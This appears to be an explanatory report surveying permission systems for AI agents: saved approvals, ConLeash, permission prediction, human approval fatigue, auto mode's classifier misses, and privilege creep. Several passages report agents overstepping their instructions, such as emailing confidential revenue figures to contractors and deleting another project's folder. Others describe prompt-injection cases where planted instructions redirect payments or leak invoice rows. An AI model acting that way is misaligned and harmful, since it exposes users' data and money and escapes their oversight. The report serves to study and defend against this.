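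| Last used | 4 December 2026 | Review |

Nobody has to fill in the access matrix by hand, because the application can work out any cell from these rows. For subject s and resource o at time t:

M[s, o] = the union of actions(g) over every grant g that covers s and o and is in force at t

A grant is in force until it expires or someone withdraws it. If a grant that allows the action is in force, the application checks that grant's conditions. On 15 March, the invoice agent can create a £3,000 draft in the North queue, but not a £6,000 one. From 1 April, it can't create any drafts under this grant.

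A database can refuse to save a grant that has no expiry date, so nobody can create a permanent grant by forgetting to enter the date. The table of grants needs the same protection as a saved-approval file. The agent's database account may need to read the grants, but it shouldn't be able to add or change them.

A reviewer needs more information than the software that checks requests does. Suppose a new finance manager finds this grant in February and wants to know whether to keep it. The manager needs to know who granted it, in order to ask that person about it. The manager can use the recorded reason to check whether the work has finished, and the date of last use to see whether the agent still relies on the grant.

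The original request shows how far someone generalised it. In this example, the head of finance was looking at a payment of £1,240 to one supplier, but the grant allows payments of up to £5,000 to anyone. That may have been deliberate, but the manager can see the difference and ask about it.

If the subject is a role, the manager also needs to know who holds it. An administrator might give the role to a second agent in January without changing this row, and that agent would then have the same access to the queue. Role assignments therefore need their own record of who made them, when and why.

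Most saved approvals on a developer's computer don't include the command that the developer originally approved or the reason for approving it. The rule `Bash(npm test *)`, for example, gives only the action, and the location of the file that stores it shows which user and repository it applies to. Codex's format has an optional field for a reason, but Zhang and colleagues found that the software discarded the reason, task and project when it saved an approval.

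OpenAI fills in that field in rules for its own engineers. One rule in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows the `view` and `list` commands for proposed code changes on GitHub, and gives the reason as "read-only GitHub PR inspection". If someone later adds a command to merge those changes, a reviewer can see that it doesn't fit the stated purpose.

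## Limiting what a saved approval covers

If a clerk clicks "always allow" for one email and the software stores only the name of the mail tool, the invoice agent can email anyone and attach any file it can read. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tool-wide approvals are common for tools on MCP servers. Claude Code and the code editor Cursor set fairly detailed limits on their built-in tools but offer only a tool-wide choice when an MCP server provides the same function.

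Tying a saved approval to one project limits where the agent must be working for the rule to apply, but not what the tool can reach. If a user chooses to always allow file searches in a sales project, the agent can search the user's whole home folder while it works on that project. Li and colleagues described four cases of this kind to 16 people, and in each case most said they hadn't expected it.

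### How ConLeash compares calls

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that intercepts an agent's calls to MCP servers and saves narrower approvals. It describes each call by four attributes:

| Attribute | What it records | When a call stays within an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Input scope | Where the data comes from | The source is the same or smaller, as a file is smaller than its folder |
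| Output destination | Where the result goes | The destination is the same or lies inside the approved one |
| Data sensitivity | Whether the call handles sensitive data | The approval covers data of that kind |
| Effects | Reading, writing, deleting, or running programs | The approval includes every effect of the call |

A call c runs without a question only if it lies within an earlier approval a on all four attributes:

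c ⊑ a if in(c) ⊑ in(a), out(c) ⊑ out(a), data(c) ⊆ data(a) and effects(c) ⊆ effects(a)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no wider than". It defines a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Reading one file is narrower than reading its whole folder. But reading the whole folder and writing to one file in it are unranked, because each allows something the other doesn't. An approval for one therefore never covers the other.

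In ConLeash, a single approval has to cover the whole call. AC4A, the prototype described in Section 3, can combine several grants, which is useful for time intervals but would be dangerous here. Suppose a user has let the agent read the home folder and, separately, send sales brochures to a customer. Neither approval alone covers sending the customer a file from the home folder, so ConLeash prompts the user.

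If several ordinary rules match a call, ConLeash applies the most specific one. If they conflict and none is the most specific, it prompts the user.

ConLeash's ordering of destinations places the internal network within the public internet, so an approval to send data to public addresses also covers the company's own servers, where a mistake might do more damage. A rule that names a particular address avoids this.

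### A file search and an email

In Li and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent wants to search for prices in the folder `/project/sales/`. No approval covers this yet, so ConLeash asks and offers choices of different widths, such as the current file or the whole folder. The user picks the folder. ConLeash saves a rule that lets the agent read ordinary data there and bring it into its own working context. Here is how it would treat some later calls:

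| Later call | How it exceeds the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder for discounts | It doesn't | Runs |
| Search `/home/` | Wider input scope | Asks the user |
| Read a password file in the sales folder | Sensitive data | Asks the user |
| Delete an old price list in the sales folder | New effect | Asks the user |

The agent also wants to email the customer a brochure. The input is a file in the sales folder, the destination is the public internet, the data is ordinary and the effect is writing. These attributes don't distinguish one outside address from another, so ConLeash can add a pattern that names particular files or recipients. Its choices for an email limit both the attachment and the recipient. Suppose the user allows any ordinary file from the sales folder to go to this customer. The agent can then send the customer a price list without asking, but it has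 to ask before it emails a different customer or attaches a file from another folder.

Each time ConLeash asks a new question, the user can widen the rules. For example, if the user has approved reading two files in the same folder, ConLeash can replace both rules with one for the folder. Li and colleagues suggest that an ideal system might look for the smallest set of rules that reproduces all the user's past answers. Taken literally, that goal would lead to very broad rules, because if a user had always said yes, a single rule allowing everything would match every answer. In practice, ConLeash proposes a few candidate rules and lets the user choose, so the user can still pick the widest.

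### Prohibitions that no approval can override

Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, before or during a session. One of the paper's examples is "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". If a call breaks a prohibition, ConLeash blocks it without asking the user, regardless of what the user has approved.

An agent could get around a simple check on file locations by copying or compressing a file first. In the sales example, the user later allows a search of `/home/`, and the agent finds a sensitive file there, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so it marks the archive as sensitive and blocks the email. When the agent runs a program, ConLeash always marks the output as sensitive because it can't determine what the program did. This is safe but probably leads to some unnecessary questions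 for the user.

ConLeash uses a language model to translate each prohibition into a formal rule. In a separate request, the model writes test cases, such as a call that the rule should refuse, and it must rewrite any rule that fails them. Some prohibitions still don't work because the rule language can't express them. For example, ConLeash couldn't enforce the benchmark prohibition "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it had no way to distinguish the company's email addresses from outside ones. It blocked 341 of the benchmark's 356 prohibited steps. In the user study, 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three were too vague to translate, such as "don't touch my photos".

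### How well ConLeash performed

The benchmark contains 984 traces, each a sequence of 2 to 19 tool calls. Li and colleagues had a language model write them from the tool descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, then reviewed them by hand. In 203 traces, every call stays within what the user has approved. In 640, the agent later goes beyond an approval, and in 141 it breaks a prohibition.

ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It asked about all 1,440 calls that exceeded an approval and let 98.3% of the harmless calls run. It got every step right in 96.1% of the traces where the agent used one server, but in only 82.6% of those where it used several. Many of the errors were unnecessary questions, which arose when the model described two similar calls differently.

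The model is a weak point because it translates each call into the four attributes, which an ordinary program then compares with the saved rules. If the model labels a sensitive file as ordinary, the program checks the rules against incorrect information. Labelling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call, while the comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the labels in advance would remove most of the delay.

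They also collected 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies, with 1,435 tool calls in all. They labelled 291 calls as boundary crossings, meaning that the call went beyond what the user had already approved. They then replayed the sessions under different systems:

| System | Crossings caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a whole tool or server | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 |
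| ConLeash | 278 |

The zero follows from the definition, since a tool-wide approval stops all further prompts for that tool. About one call in five crossed a boundary in ordinary work, so tool-wide approvals would have kept many decisions from these developers. The paper doesn't report how often ConLeash also prompted them about the other 1,144 calls, so it's unclear how many unnecessary prompts it produces in real work.

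The 16 participants in the user study each tried ConLeash and a conventional prompt with a tool-wide "always allow". They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt. ConLeash's saved rules let 41.9% of calls run without prompting the user. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. One of the researchers moderated each session by video call, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

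In four of the six comparison tasks, the agent went beyond its instructions. For example, it sent a client a project update as requested, then emailed confidential revenue figures to two outside contractors. ConLeash prompts the user again at that point, but the paper doesn't report how many participants refused. The study is therefore good evidence that people will use narrower approvals when software offers them, but it doesn't establish that narrower approvals prevent more harm.

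### What counts as a crossing

Li and colleagues labelled the real sessions using the same four attributes and ordering that ConLeash uses. They derived the benchmark's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure. The high scores therefore show mainly that the software applies its own definition consistently. They don't show whether that definition matches what users care about.

The definition treats a user's earlier approvals as the limits of what the user wants, which can be too strict or too loose. If a developer has approved edits in one project and then asks the agent to fix another, the agent's first edit in the second project counts as a crossing, even though the developer just requested it. But an agent that may delete files in a folder can delete the wrong one without a crossing. The four attributes also don't include amounts of money, so payment drafts of £50 and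 £50,000 to the same supplier would look identical.

Another approach is to compare each call with what the task needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) does this to measure how much unneeded access a protection system leaves open. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing one scheduled payment to the new amount. A planted instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect a different scheduled payment to an attacker. Ajar checks whether the protection system would allow each call, even if the agent never attempts the second. A system fails the test if it would allow the attacker's call, even if the user previously approved the tool.

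Auto mode judges whether an action looks risky and doesn't record which folders or recipients the user has approved. In one replayed session, an agent working in `projectA` deleted a folder in `projectB`. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary local file operation, while ConLeash flagged it because the user had approved work only in `projectA`. Many users would want to be asked before such a deletion. But most of the 285 crossings that auto mode allowed may have been harmless, so its score of 6 out of 291 doesn't measure how well it stops dangerous actions. Li and colleagues describe the two systems as complementary.

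### Predicting the user's answer

If every crossing that ConLeash caught in the real sessions had led to a question, the developers would have answered five or six per session. Some researchers want software to answer these questions for the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research systems that let permissions differ between users. Five predicted permissions from the context, usually including the user's current request, and one predicted them from the user's past decisions.

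That system, described in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), predicts whether a user would share a piece of data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. It doesn't cover other actions, such as making a payment. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people recruited online to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

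The prediction combines two methods. The first gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions along with details such as age range and attitude to privacy. The second looks for other people who made similar decisions, much as a shop recommends products, and passes its more confident suggestions to the language model. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the user's history the model had:

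| Earlier requests in the user's history | Correct predictions | Share of refused data the system would have released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

In the test data, 69.3% of the answers were "share", so a program that always shared would have been right more often than the model with no history. It would also have released everything people wanted to withhold, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. The last column is more informative, and it shows that even with the full history, the system would have shared about one in seven of the items that users had said never to share.

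When Wu and colleagues accepted only confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the system answered only 25.9% of the questions and left the rest to the user. That would still save users some effort, particularly if they kept control of data such as bank details and passports, where preferences varied most.

Average accuracy can also hide poor results for particular people. The system predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users with the worst results. It did badly when a person's choices varied between areas of life. One participant usually shared data about travel, health and the home but withheld data about finance, shopping and social life. The system was right about this person only 49.0% of the time, possibly because it applied patterns from the areas where they usually shared data to the areas where they withheld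 it.

Wu and colleagues also tested predictions only against "always" and "never" responses, which made up less than half of the total. In the rest, participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time. A working product would have to recognise those cases too, and the 85.1% figure doesn't measure how well it would do so.

A saved rule is easier to inspect than a prediction because a user can read what it allows. The decision it produces also stays the same until someone changes the rule. Sharma and colleagues used Ajar to test five systems, including auto mode and Wu and colleagues' assistant. They found that the measured amount of unneeded access could change when a different model made the decisions, and even when they put the same questions to the same system twice.

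*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2026) criticises prediction from past examples as unreliable and opaque. It proposes a system called ARIEL, which checks whether an earlier decision logically settles a new one. For example, a user who has agreed to give a travel service their full address has already agreed to reveal their city, but agreeing to reveal the city doesn't settle whether the service may have the street address. Like ConLeash, ARIEL reuses a decision only where the new request falls within the old one, but it judges this by the meaning of the data.

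### Turning one answer into a broader rule

A system can also turn a single answer into a general rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test platform with six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways. One of them does this, and the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026).

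In an example from the introduction to *Janus*, an agent manages a user's inbox, and someone writes to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows. If the user says yes, a rule such as "send event details to people who ask" would fit that answer but would also let strangers have the details. "Send reunion details to this address" would be safer, but the agent would have to ask again when a cousin wrote. One answer doesn't contain enough information to choose between these rules, so the system must guess or, as ConLeash does, ask the user how broad the rule should be.

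Brigham and colleagues tested the six assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. No assistant was best in every situation. User input could improve privacy and security considerably, and AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding. They concluded that designers must account for permission fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts. Because the users were simulated, these results can help designers compare assistants but can't establish how often real people would choose badly.

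### Habit or preference

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may keep approving out of fatigue. They base this on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Fatigue is a problem for any system that learns from approvals, because the system has to assume that they reflect what the user wants. A log with 20 approvals of the same command looks the same whether the developer read the requests or not.

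Prediction could make this worse if the system learns from careless approvals and then stops asking, because the user loses the prompts that might have led to a correction. Wu and colleagues' participants often agreed to share data that a task didn't need, so a system that predicted their answers perfectly would still share too much. ConLeash has the same problem, since a tired user can choose the broadest option just to end the questions. Its advantage is that a narrow rule stays narrow until the user widens it, however often the agent uses it.

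Refusals are hard to interpret too. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the agent's whole approach. A developer who refuses a command that deletes a test database may object to deleting that database, or to deleting any data to solve the problem. If the saved rule covers only the exact command, the agent could still try to delete the data another way. A rule against all deletion would prevent that, but it may also block cleanup the developer asks for the next day.

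## How well people set rules and judge requests

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account. Careful reviewers could also approve this many, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look at plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates aren't fully comparable.

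### What users' settings look like

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It doesn't say what the 5% and 43% are shares of, and there are two possibilities:

- **All active command-line users.** In that case, 48% of users had an extremely broad rule, and they made up nearly everyone who had written a rule at all.
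- **Users who had written a rule.** In that case, the figure is 48% of 49.5%, or about 24% of active command-line users.

Even on the second reading, about one user in four had a rule that let the agent run almost anything. Anthropic also reported that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Sixty-two percent of users had either used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines two very different choices, since the mode turns off nearly all prompts, while one click may save only a rule for `npm test *`. The mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. Frequent users count for more in this second figure because it is a share of sessions.

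These figures date from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode does not apply the broadest allow rules, but they stay in the settings files (see Section 4).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

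### Anthropic's experiment with paid testers

To find out how well people spot a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

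The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from its totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. So in this experiment, people were a poor backup for the classifier as well as a poor replacement for it.

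Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people over time. The drop is still consistent with permission fatigue.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, however, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's ordinary use.

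Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Where automatic reviewers fail

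Auto mode's error rate depends heavily on the kind of danger:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 91 actions that exceeded a deliberately ambiguous request | 70% |

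The first three results come from Anthropic. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

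In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test focused on this weakness, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests that had a clear aim but often unclear limits. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster that also runs other jobs with similar names. The researchers decided in advance which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel.

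The classifier reviewed 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them. It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions (31.9%), so making it stricter would have caused more unnecessary refusals. The classifier can't look up who owns a job because it doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier commands.

Another 51 unsafe actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode approves without review. Including these, auto mode allowed 81.0% of all unsafe actions. In these tests, the list of running jobs was a file in the project folder, and if the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the list instead. Most programming projects don't work this way, so the 81.0% partly reflects the design of the test. The lack of review would matter in a project whose files control live systems.

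Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They ran each request once, with one model, in April 2026. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, the share of synthetic attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

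A command can also look harmless because the danger is in a program it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. In one, a tool for deploying a website also replaced the site's source code with a comment. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no reviewer and in 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's model might have done better or worse.

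Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of tasks and blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of those harmless tasks because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

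The researchers built this set of tasks around the problem Caper addresses. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, where harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network while it tries a command.

Reviewing each call can catch mistakes that a stored permission misses. In the rent example from Section 6, the agent must change a scheduled payment to 1,200. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode allowed this amount and refused 0 and 0.01. AC4A, with permissions written by the same model, allowed all three amounts. This is a single example, but it fits AC4A's difficulty with limits on amounts.

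The prompt injection results are weaker evidence of how well the reviewer works. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, with an average of only 0.09% succeeding in `bypassPermissions` mode. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

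### When people write the rules in advance

Software developers know more than most people about what a command can do. Yan studied 113 people who don't work in the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond those goals, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

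Yan compared three designs. In the first group, people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and asked the person about the other ten. In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

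| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

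The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule looks like a cautious compromise, but it leaves the decision to whatever the person clicks when the prompt appears. The table follows all 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people):

| Rule | Actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the person approved them | 66 |
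| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. In 56 cases, someone had said before the simulation that the assistant should never do something similar, but later had an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of those 56 actions.

It isn't clear why this group approved more requests. Their "never" rules had already removed some of the actions they would have refused, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel already protected, but Yan didn't test this.

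The categories were also too broad for some decisions. A person who chose "never" for spending money would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. All the requests to access private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing people needed in that category. But they couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of the people asked in each group approved it, perhaps because they wanted the call. Yan's measure shows whether a design kept the assistant within its assigned task, and that limit may be stricter than the user wants.

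The study took each person about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. The result was similar without them, but excluding them left only 16 people in the group.

Yan's automatic review performed much worse against overreach than auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment because it passed overreach actions to a person instead of blocking them. Yan's model correctly identified all seven overreach actions, and a person approved every one that ran in that group.

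Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" in their rules, while many Claude Code users wrote rules that allow almost any command. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any requests, and then handled at most 18 requests. Anthropic says its prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, which gives developers a much stronger reason to stop the prompts.

### What the prompt shows

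People may also approve bad requests because the prompt leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent's work. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person reading the request can't tell that the file contains the full rows.

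The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four prompts, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
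| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary said that the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. Users who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but the summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, because each version had only 20 users. People also took about twice as long to decide with the summary as with the short description, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts.

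Such a summary also depends on software that correctly tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 107 of 120 violations. In a real product, the prompt for a missed violation would not mention it, and a confidently worded summary might make the person less careful.

People stopped a much larger share of bad requests in this study and in Yan's than in Anthropic's:

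| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Participants in the other two studies had little to do except judge requests, and bad ones came up often enough to keep them alert. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish and saw one dangerous request among many safe ones. The bad requests also ranged from plainly dangerous commands to a lounge pass that someone might want. No study varied only how common bad requests were, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the results. Anthropic's test is probably the closest to a long working session, in which bad requests are rare and the user is thinking about something else.

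### How software practitioners say they decide

In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues reported how software practitioners handle permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which agrees with the decline in Anthropic's experiment. One interviewee said they cared about permissions at first but stopped because the requests were so similar.

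These self-reports probably overstate how careful the practitioners are. In response to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were different people, but their results suggest that someone can believe they pay close attention and still approve a dangerous command.

The practitioners' attention depended on the request and the situation:

- 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
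- 63.6% looked more carefully at unexpected requests.
- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.
- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.
- 56.1% would never let an agent run commands as the system's administrator.

The last two limits are firm enough to write as deny rules or enforce with a sandbox, so they don't have to depend on someone paying attention. Many saved rules, such as those that allow every Python command, probably contradict limits like these.

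An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. More precise permissions would have prevented this. In the survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach. ConLeash's study of 16 people suggests users will choose narrower approvals if software offers them.

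The most common request, made by 57.9%, was for a lasting record of what the agent had done. One interviewee wanted every command logged to provide an audit trail. Another wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using files. In the survey, 45.8% wanted to see more clearly which resources the agent had accessed.

A complete log may not help much if nobody reads it. Of all 115 respondents, 67.0% said they check an agent's reasoning or logs to understand its work. However, 42.1% of those asked about permissions said they sometimes skip its reasoning or stop reading partway through because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used.

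## How standing grants become too broad

A grant that fits an agent's work when an administrator writes it can be far too broad a year later. Suppose the invoice agent's work stays the same for a year and needs the same six permissions throughout, while the company makes these changes:

| What happened | Permissions added | Total held |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received what it needs | Six, as listed in Section 1 | 6 |
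| The pilot involved filing and deleting test invoices | Invoice folder: create, delete | 8 |
| An outdated supplier record stopped a run | Supplier register: create, change | 10 |
| A manager wanted a weekly summary of sent emails, then changed jobs | Outgoing mail: read | 11 |
| Another agent with the same role had to correct the ledger | Ledger: create, change | 13 |
| The clerk who releases payments went on holiday | Payment queue: change | 14 |

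Each change solved a real problem, and nobody at the company chose the total of 14.

When standing grants become too broad, security specialists call it privilege creep. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its international partners warned of it in guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to Apostolu's *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*. They tell organisations to find out exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, and to check again as that changes. Kovalsky writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that few US agencies can list on demand what an agent can reach. Apostolu and Kovalsky work for Okta and Netskope, which sell security products.

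### Why additions outrun removals

If a permission is missing, the agent's run fails and someone who needs the result complains to the administrators. An excess permission causes no failure, so nobody reports it.

Removing a permission can also cause trouble later. Suppose an administrator notices that the agent hasn't deleted anything from the invoice folder since spring. Its delete permission may be left over from the pilot, or the agent may need it for a year-end clear-out. Keeping the permission will probably do no harm, but if the administrator removes it and the clear-out fails in January, people will blame the administrator.

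Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern among employees. Companies grant access to unblock a project, fix an issue or run a report, and then never revoke it.

Grants also tend to allow more than is needed to fix the problem that prompted them. Correcting the outdated supplier record required one change to one entry, but the administrator assigned the whole "supplier maintenance" role, which also lets the agent create suppliers. Kovalsky points out that broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access and nobody revisits it once the agent works. Convenience probably also explains many of the broad shell rules that Claude Code users write.

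### Pilots, job changes and shared roles

A pilot has to show results quickly. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the fastest way to get a trial agent working is often to give it a long-lived API key, a secret string that a program presents to a service. Such a key gives broad access to the service and works for anyone who has it. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

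If the pilot succeeds, the company has little reason to change the agent's access, since a new key with narrower permissions might break the agent. The old key therefore goes into production. Permission to delete invoices posed little risk when the folder held 50 test files, but it now covers the company's real records. NIST's article draws on public comments and discussions with industry, so it is good evidence that the pattern is familiar, but it doesn't measure how common the pattern is.

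An agent's owner may be the only person who knows why the agent has a certain permission. In the example, the manager who wanted the weekly email summary moved to another department. The new manager doesn't read the summary and doesn't know that it was the only reason the agent could read sent mail. Apostolu adds that large organisations keep accounts in several systems, so a security team may have to compare logs from all of them to find out whether an account kept its access after a personnel change.

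A job change can also give an agent new permissions directly if the agent uses its owner's credentials. If a finance manager becomes head of payroll, an agent that logs in as that manager can read payroll files from the first day. The company may also leave the manager's old finance access in place so that the agent keeps working, which gives both the manager and the agent more access than they should have.

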